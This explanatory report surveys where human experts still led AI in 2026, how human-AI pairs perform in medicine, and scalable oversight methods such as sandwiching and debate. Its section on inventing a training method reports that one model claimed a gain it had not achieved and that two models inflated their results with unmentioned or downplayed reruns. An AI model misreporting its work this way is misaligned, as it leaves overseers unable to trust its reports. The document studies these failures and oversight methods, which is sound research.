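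Forecasters have done conspicuously badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. One such miss would prove little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, though they may all come from the same mistake about how quickly AI is improving.

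AI specialists forecast AI developments better than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, although only on four questions. AI may therefore be one of the few areas where domain expertise still gives human forecasters an advantage over both generalists and bots. To find out, an organiser would have to give AI researchers and the best forecasting bots the same new questions about AI.

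## Where else did human experts still lead in 2026?

In late 2026, human experts probably had their strongest lead in open-ended research, where AI agents handled the programming but did not produce original results that experts thought worth publishing. People still led in freelance work, but by a much smaller margin than a year earlier. In mathematics, a human lead that made headlines in June had mostly disappeared by October.

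### Mathematics: a lead that lasted about four months

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests AI on problems that researchers have solved but not yet published, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. In the June 2026 round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten such problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the anonymised answers, passing those that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

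The best of the four systems, ProofCouncil, solved six problems, and together the four solved seven. ProofCouncil is a scaffold in which models from three companies check and improve ChatGPT's answers. *Nature* headlined its report *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

The human side was guaranteed a score of ten, because the organisers only accepted problems that someone had already solved. They had also tried the problems on several models beforehand, and none solved any of the final ten. No mathematician attempted the whole set in a day, and a specialist in one field would probably have failed most of the problems outside it. So the round showed that experts working in their own fields, for as long as they needed, could solve problems that the AI systems couldn't. Some strong systems, including Google's Aletheia and the full version of Claude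 Mythos, were left out because the rules allowed only publicly available models.

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the proof of a similar one from an earlier paper by the problem's author, and several of the answers copied phrases from that paper without citing it. But one system solved a problem about random processes with a new method that impressed the referees.

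First Proof ran another round in early October, with ten new problems and newer models. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model without a scaffold each solved two more problems than in June, at a lower cost.

| System | June score | October score | June cost | October cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofCouncil | 7 | 9 | $3,200 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | 7 | $117 | $36 |

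The table gives ProofCouncil seven for June, the score implied by an increase of two, although Castelvecchi reported six. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* put the best score at "six or seven", so the discrepancy may come from a borderline answer. Each round used a different set of ten problems, so a gain of two could be luck. However, every October problem was solved by at least one system, whereas three of the June problems had gone unsolved.

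When experts lose their lead also depends on the model. In the October round, a scaffold built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, made major errors in every answer.

Other results from the same autumn make it hard to attribute the improvement to luck. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 previously unsolved problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

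On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Nine months earlier, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) had concluded from First Proof's trial round that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians".

A human expert chose the direction of the Riemann proof, at least in part. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

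People may also still be better at explaining mathematics. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, which TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls unreadable to humans. In First Proof's October round, reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers. First Proof has not tested whether AI can propose interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider that work at least as important as proving things, but had no concrete proposal for measuring it.

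### Inventing a method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a new way to train language models. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised AI training chips (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to improve on a strong existing method without internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it.

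On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's method also made training much slower. After Epoch AI corrected for this and excluded parts that broke the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it had.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. A researcher who delegated this project would have had to check everything, which takes away much of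 the benefit of delegating.

The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score among the models by rebuilding part of the human method without credit, but it still fell short of the original. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because Epoch AI picked a human idea that had worked, while many of the ideas researchers try fail and never become papers. Nobody knows how often a human team with the same 3,000 hours would have matched that idea.

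### Writing a research paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents could search the web, but the human answers weren't online. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' versions as if for a leading conference and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

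The agents completed all the engineering without help, and some of the directions they proposed impressed the reviewers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak negative results, and presented these as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same reasons human reviewers later gave, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

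The agents had only six days, while the human authors had months. But both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a later deadline alone would probably not have been enough for them to succeed.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own views about how to answer the questions. Two papers are also a very small sample. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for taking a side in the debate about AI automating its own development. They tried to offset this by recruiting colleagues who disagreed with them. The team still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first ideas, so the overall verdict seems more secure than the explanation. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and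 a different scaffold, it saw nearly all the same failures.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 paid projects that people had already completed in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's.

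In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 41.3% looks a long way from 100%, but an AI system as good as the freelancers would not score 100% either. Suppose two equally good freelancers both did every project, and evaluators judged their work equal on a fraction t of the projects. Each of them would then do at least as well as the other on

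(1 + t) / 2

of the projects. With ties on 20% of projects, that is 60%. Parity therefore lies somewhere above 50%, depending on how common ties are, and Fable 5.2 was still below it. The professionals it was up against were also experienced, with 89 earlier jobs on average, and they offered samples of their past work, presumably good ones. An average freelancer's lead might be smaller, or gone.

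But the index leaves out work that may suit people better. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to a client, and checked that each brief contained everything needed to do the job. Part of the skill in ordinary freelance work is finding out what a client wants but hasn't written down.

Some of those unwritten requirements remain even in this test. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring the work against detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still not be professional quality, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgment instead.

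### Programmers on their own code

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment relevant to the value of local knowledge. According to Simon Willison's blog, it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. One participant, who wrote about the experience on domenic.me, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

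Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. This shows no augmentation in speed, but it doesn't show that the programmers were better than the AI, because nobody tested the AI alone. One plausible reason for the slowdown is that someone who knows a large program well can go straight to the right place in it, while explaining the job to an AI tool and correcting its work takes time. But METR didn't compare these programmers with people new to the code, so the experiment can't confirm that knowing the code made the difference.

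A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that ten programmers from the original group were now 18% faster with AI, while 47 new recruits were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

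A programmer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven would take nine hours each and three would take two hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the programmer leaves the three tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. The slowdown of early 2025 may have been real, but it is no longer good evidence of how AI affects experienced programmers.

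### Easy questions, answered every time

*Humanity's First Exam* tests a different kind of human advantage, using questions that need no special training. The best models already answer 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, so Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency. They wrote three close variants of each starting question and calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four versions four times. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63%.

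If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it only a 70% chance of getting all 16 tries at a question right (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Weaker models were more erratic. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes did.

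The exam doesn't show that people are more consistent, because no one answered the same question twice. People got 91% of the starting questions right. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is unknown but surely higher, since a person who can count the mugs in a picture will usually count them correctly again.

Visual perception is a more likely human strength. Errors in perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Most often, the models misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. Models did best on mathematics and worst on vision, while people did best on vision and worst on mathematics. More reasoning didn't help the models much with vision. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical questions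 but only 3 on visual ones.

Almost any sighted adult has this ability, so it is not domain expertise. It may still matter in expert work that depends on images, such as radiology, but there the expert also needs to know what the images mean.

### Why did some leads last longer?

Where human experts still led seems to have depended partly on how easily an AI system, or the company training it, could tell a good result from a bad one. A computer can check a formal proof, but a researcher may not know for months whether a line of work was worth pursuing. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed largely because they judged this badly.

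Unclear feedback can't be the whole explanation, though. It also makes learning harder for people, as it did for the political experts Tetlock studied. And the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, even though the index has no automatic scoring. Models may have learned general skills from tasks with clear answers and applied them to tasks without clear answers.

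Humans can also keep winning for a while in contests with quick feedback. In July 2025 the programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI model, which came second, in the heuristic contest at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Contestants had ten hours to find the best solution they could to a problem with no known perfect answer. A program can score each attempt immediately, which should suit a search-heavy AI system, so a win from 2025 is weak evidence of a human lead in late 2026.

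Experts also know unwritten requirements, such as what a client will accept or how much evidence a conference expects. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could read thousands of published papers but still misjudged how much evidence they needed. This advantage may not last. Some of this knowledge is like Meehl's broken leg, and stops being an advantage once someone tells the model. The rest is taste, which is harder to put into a brief, though models could perhaps learn it from enough examples of accepted and rejected work.

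Even a narrow human lead can limit how much AI speeds up a whole project. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Making 90% of the work 100 times faster speeds up the project about nine times. If AI can help with only half of the work, the same hundredfold improvement merely doubles the speed.

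## Does adding a human expert improve on the AI alone?

Adding a human expert usually doesn't improve on the AI alone once the AI is better than the expert. In experiments published up to 2026, people generally did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The exceptions were mostly tasks where the person was better than the AI, or where people and AI answered separately and someone combined their answers.

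### What the experiments found on average

The experiments on hotel reviews and birds were part of the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Some measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

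On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with AI at about the 74th percentile of people without it. But the pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two partners working alone. The next table shows how much this comparison depended on the task and on whether the person or the AI was stronger.

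| Results included | Pair compared with the better partner alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Decision tasks ask people to choose from a fixed set of options, while creation tasks ask them to produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between decision and creation tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does well.

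The partners' relative strength mattered even more, as in the hotel-review and bird experiments. Centaur chess fits this pattern, since the human contribution seems to have shrunk as engines improved. In over 95% of the systems studied, the person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision.

Most of these systems were older programs, so the results might not have held for language models. Vaccaro and colleagues checked this in their October 2026 update, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no experiments with the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53, and the pairs scored 0.35 below the better partner. Excluding eight outliers from the 54 experiments that had tested the AI alone reduced that gap to 0.20. AI agents did most of the reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

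The average result held in the update, but some details changed. In 2024, explaining the AI's advice to people made no significant difference. In the update, people improved more when they got an explanation, although the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for chance results. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so it probably provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Those models outperform people on more tasks, which should make synergy rarer if the 2024 pattern still holds.

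### When does overriding the AI help?

Like an expert who overrules a statistical formula, a person who overrides an AI has to correct more mistakes than they introduce. The pair's number of right answers is

AI's right answers + correct overrides − harmful overrides.

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor gets 80.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI right | 74 | 16 |
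| AI wrong | 6 | 4 |

If the pair always goes with the doctor's answer, it gets six more cases right and 16 more wrong, which brings the total to 80. If the doctor overrides the AI in just seven cases, five correctly and two wrongly, the total is 90 + 5 − 2 = 93. A doctor who is worse than the AI can therefore improve on its result. To reach 93, the doctor has to catch five of the six mistakes they could correct and accept the AI's answer in 14 of the 16 cases where only the AI is right.

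Improving on the AI becomes harder as the AI gets better, even if the doctor stays just as good. The doctor has far fewer errors to correct but could still wrongly override many correct answers. Suppose a newer AI gets 980 of 1,000 cases right, and the doctor still gets 800, including 12 of the 20 the AI gets wrong. The doctor is then wrong on 192 of the cases the AI gets right. If the doctor is as good as before at choosing when to override, 10 overrides will be correct and 24 will be harmful, and the total will fall from 980 to 966.

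The doctor may still be worth having if some errors are worse than others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person can help by preventing rare but very serious mistakes, even if average accuracy falls. In the example, the doctor's review would reduce total harm if the ten mistakes it prevented were on average more than 2.4 times as serious as the 24 it caused.

No general rule for combining the two opinions removes the risk. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that a rule for turning two parties' well-calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The theorem still allows for a party who steps in only when certain that the other has made an obvious mistake, as with Meehl's broken leg. It only rules out a guarantee, so a combination can still do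 well in practice if the two parties' errors differ in a helpful way.

### Doctors with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the best-known trial of AI-assisted doctors, published as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

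Experts in the trial had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, so the trial did not clearly show that GPT-4 helped them. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, higher than the experts who used it.

Every surviving transcript shows the doctors using the model, so they hadn't ignored it. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good answers, but the trial didn't measure this. The researchers had also refined their own prompt beforehand, which probably gave GPT-4 alone an advantage over GPT-4 answering a doctor's improvised questions. The score for GPT-4 alone comes from three runs through six cases, so its lead over the unassisted doctors could plausibly be from 2 to 30 points.

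A year later, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors the same cases with a different interface. The researchers customised GPT-4 to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, list the disagreements and criticise both assessments. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion and revising their answers. Revising raised their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

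The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' score. The AI clearly helped the doctors, but there is still no sign that the doctors improved on the AI alone. The interface may explain why these doctors gained more than those in the first trial, but nobody in the second trial used an ordinary chatbot for comparison, and a facilitator had shown the doctors how to paste in the whole case.

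The AI's second opinion was also less independent than Everett and colleagues intended. They told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but judging by the transcripts, those answers seem to have influenced its analysis anyway. An AI that follows the doctor's first impression is less likely to correct it.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial, with 58 doctors in Pakistan who had learned to use AI. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those without it averaged 42.6%. GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the assisted doctors. Both groups had received the training, so the trial doesn't show how much the training helped. The unassisted doctors also scored much lower than those in the American trials, which left more room for improvement.

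Doctors outscored the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial. These cases involved warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed. Someone who could have recognised such cases, and accepted the AI's answers to the rest, would have outscored both the AI alone and the doctors alone.

In medicine, adding a human expert has rarely improved on the AI alone so far. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

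### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Automation bias means accepting an automated system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

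| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. They also got about 18% of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was right. These percentages imply that, over all 40 mammograms, the very experienced group got about 71% right and the inexperienced group about 62%. Copying every suggestion would have gotten 70% right.

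Real systems make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a hospital.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, who looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

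People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course could consult ChatGPT about six cases. For half of them, the researchers inserted serious errors into its advice on three cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, NEJM Clinician reports, so the average effect probably understates the harm to those who did. Players in the university CTF were no more careful with their assistant's suggestions.

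People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found that people distrust and override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, yet seeing some of them still made the radiologists less accurate. The study asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history, which the AI didn't use, did. Accuracy was measured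 as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of the conditions have no definitive test.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's. This improved their accuracy when the AI was very confident but reduced it when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also mistakenly treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

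Suppose a radiologist and an AI start from even odds and each estimate an 80% chance of disease, or odds of 4 to 1, based only on the same faint shadow. Someone who treats the estimates as independent evidence will multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. The right answer is still 80%, because both estimates rest on the same evidence. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, people who only underweight the AI still benefit from seeing its predictions, but people who double-count the evidence can end up less accurate than they were without the AI's predictions.

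The AI in this experiment was an image classifier published in 2019. A newer model that also used the clinical history could provide some of what the radiologists contributed.

### Should both judge every case?

If people combine advice badly, it may be better to give each case to either the AI or the expert. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to find the best way to assign cases to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, taking the cost of the radiologist's time into account. For most cases, the best choice was the AI or the radiologist alone. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI.

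Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and the doctor gets 80. The AI is confident in 70 cases, of which it gets 68 right, and unsure about the other 30, of which it gets 22 right. If the doctor would get 25 of those 30 right, handing them to the doctor gives 68 + 25 = 93 right answers. That equals the total from the successful overrides, but the doctor reads only 30 cases and never has to decide whether to trust the AI. If the doctor would get only 20 of the 30 right, the total drops to 88.

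It is easier for a hospital to measure in advance which group of cases its doctors handle better than to ask a doctor to recognise each mistake. But nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. The method would also work badly with the overconfident models in Radiology's Last Exam, because they would hand over too few cases.

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which included about 106,000 women, divided the work less extremely. An AI assessed the risk in each mammogram, so most needed one radiologist instead of the usual two. Sánchez reports that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the remaining radiologist improved on it.

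The expert and the AI can also each judge every case without seeing the other's answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI were more accurate than those from people alone or AI alone, because the two tended to make different errors.

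A majority vote shows why this can work, and when it stops working. Suppose two doctors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 90%, and all their errors are independent. The majority is right if both doctors are right (64% of the time), or if exactly one is (32%) and the AI agrees with that one:

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.90 = 92.8%.

The combined vote of the doctors and the AI is more accurate than the AI alone. But if the AI's accuracy rises to 98%, the vote is right only 95.4% of the time, so adding the doctors makes the result worse. Giving the AI's vote more weight would fix this, but the doctors would then change the answer less often.

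Finally, people and AI can do different parts of the same case. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain over the stronger partner, 0.22, could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, pairs did better relative to the stronger partner when they divided the work in some way. Those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, so a proper test would give similar people the same AI and task, and change only who does what.

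## Can a person check a system that is better at the task?

A person can check a much better system if its answer is easy to verify, as with a factorisation or a computer-checked proof. People need help to check most other answers, and that help has had mixed results. Human judges who followed a debate between two AI systems picked the right answer 88% of the time in a 2024 experiment but only 58% of the time in a harder one from 2026. A weak player can also expose a serious flaw in a far stronger one, as happened in the board game Go, although a second machine was needed to find a reliable way to do it.

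### When is checking easier than producing?

Checking is easiest when a quick test accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Suppose someone asks a system for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person working by hand could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If the system answers "83 and 97", one multiplication confirms it. The person doesn't have to trust the system or understand how it found the numbers.

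Formal proofs are similar, because a program called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from earlier ones, even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read. People still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they meant to prove, which is a much shorter job.

A program is easy to check only if the tests cover everything it might have to do. A program that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 has 256² = 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try every one. With two 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the tests can only sample them, and a program that fails on just one input will almost certainly pass.

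Research plans have no such test. Suppose a system proposes 100 plans, of which 10 would lead to important results, and a reviewer approves 70% of the good plans and 20% of the rest. The reviewer approves 7 good plans and 18 bad ones, so 72% of the approved plans are bad. Carrying out all 25 would show which were good, but could take years. To choose better in advance, the reviewer needs a sense of which ideas are likely to work, which writing a good plan also requires.

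Long-term policies are even harder to check. If a government asks for a policy to raise the birth rate over 30 years, a reviewer can check the budget and look up the cited studies. But judging whether the policy will work requires a 30-year forecast, and, as with an election, nobody can rerun events to test it. A reviewer who forecasts worse than the system has no easier way to judge its answer.

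Rejecting a bad plan is still easier than confirming a good one. A reviewer who learns that the budget counts the same money twice can reject the plan without knowing anything about birth rates. Several scalable oversight methods are meant to help reviewers find such mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim of this research as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

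### Sandwiching

Researchers can test such a method only if someone can tell whether the final answers are right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" experiments, in which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) turned the proposal into a practical design.

The non-experts in the experiment know what they want but can't do the task or check the model reliably by themselves. They use the model, and perhaps other help, to get the best answers they can. Experts who didn't help them then mark the answers. For example, people with no medical training might question a model about a patient and choose a treatment, and doctors would mark their choices. The researchers then improve the method and try again, aiming to bring the non-experts up to the experts' standard.

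The 2022 paper tried the simplest method, letting people chat with an unreliable model about two sets of hard questions. The method worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) used a sandwiching design for people who ask a model to build software but can't fully specify what they want or check the result.

Sandwiching requires experts who are better than the model, and such experts are getting harder to find. Where models already match or beat doctors at diagnosis from records, doctors can't be the final authority. Researchers can use questions whose answers they know from another source, such as a later biopsy, but research plans and long-term policies can rarely be checked this way. It is also uncertain whether a method that brings a layperson up to a doctor's level would help a doctor supervise a system much better than any doctor.

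A good average score can also hide the failures that matter most, where people miss the AI's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The more successful of two kinds of AI help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on the 76 it had got wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

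*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had more success by showing people only the evidence the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. This helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The researchers let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Giving people the uncertain cases raised accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the evidence raised it to 91.3%, which is synergy. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and help that steered them towards an answer made them worse.

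### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more adversarial method, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, decides which answer is right. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The method depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

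In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Over three rounds, debaters who could read the story argued for two possible answers before judges who couldn't. The debaters quoted from the text, and software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly. For comparison, judges also answered with no help or after questioning a single AI adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time.

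| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who had read the stories got 89% of hard questions right. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so readers would probably score above 89% on these. Even so, debate brought judges who had never seen the stories close to that level. The judges were also more accurate when they were confident. They were at least 75% sure of their answers to 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

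In tests, language-model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This is encouraging, because future systems will presumably be more persuasive. However, the debaters' only advantage over the judges was having the story. A system might also reason better than its judge, or know things that it can't support with a quotation. Khan and colleagues also warn that without the quotation tool, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. The experiment had made part of a hard judgment easy to test, because checking a quotation is much like checking a factorisation.

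A newer experiment removed that help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners. About half began with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

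Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant improvement. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But guessing would score 50%, so some of the gain from debate could have come from people losing confidence in a false belief. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, which gives the final score a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%, so the result doesn't clearly show that people ended up better than chance.

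Combining several people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

AI judges had mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that replaced human judges with a cheaper model might therefore make its oversight worse by adding a debate.

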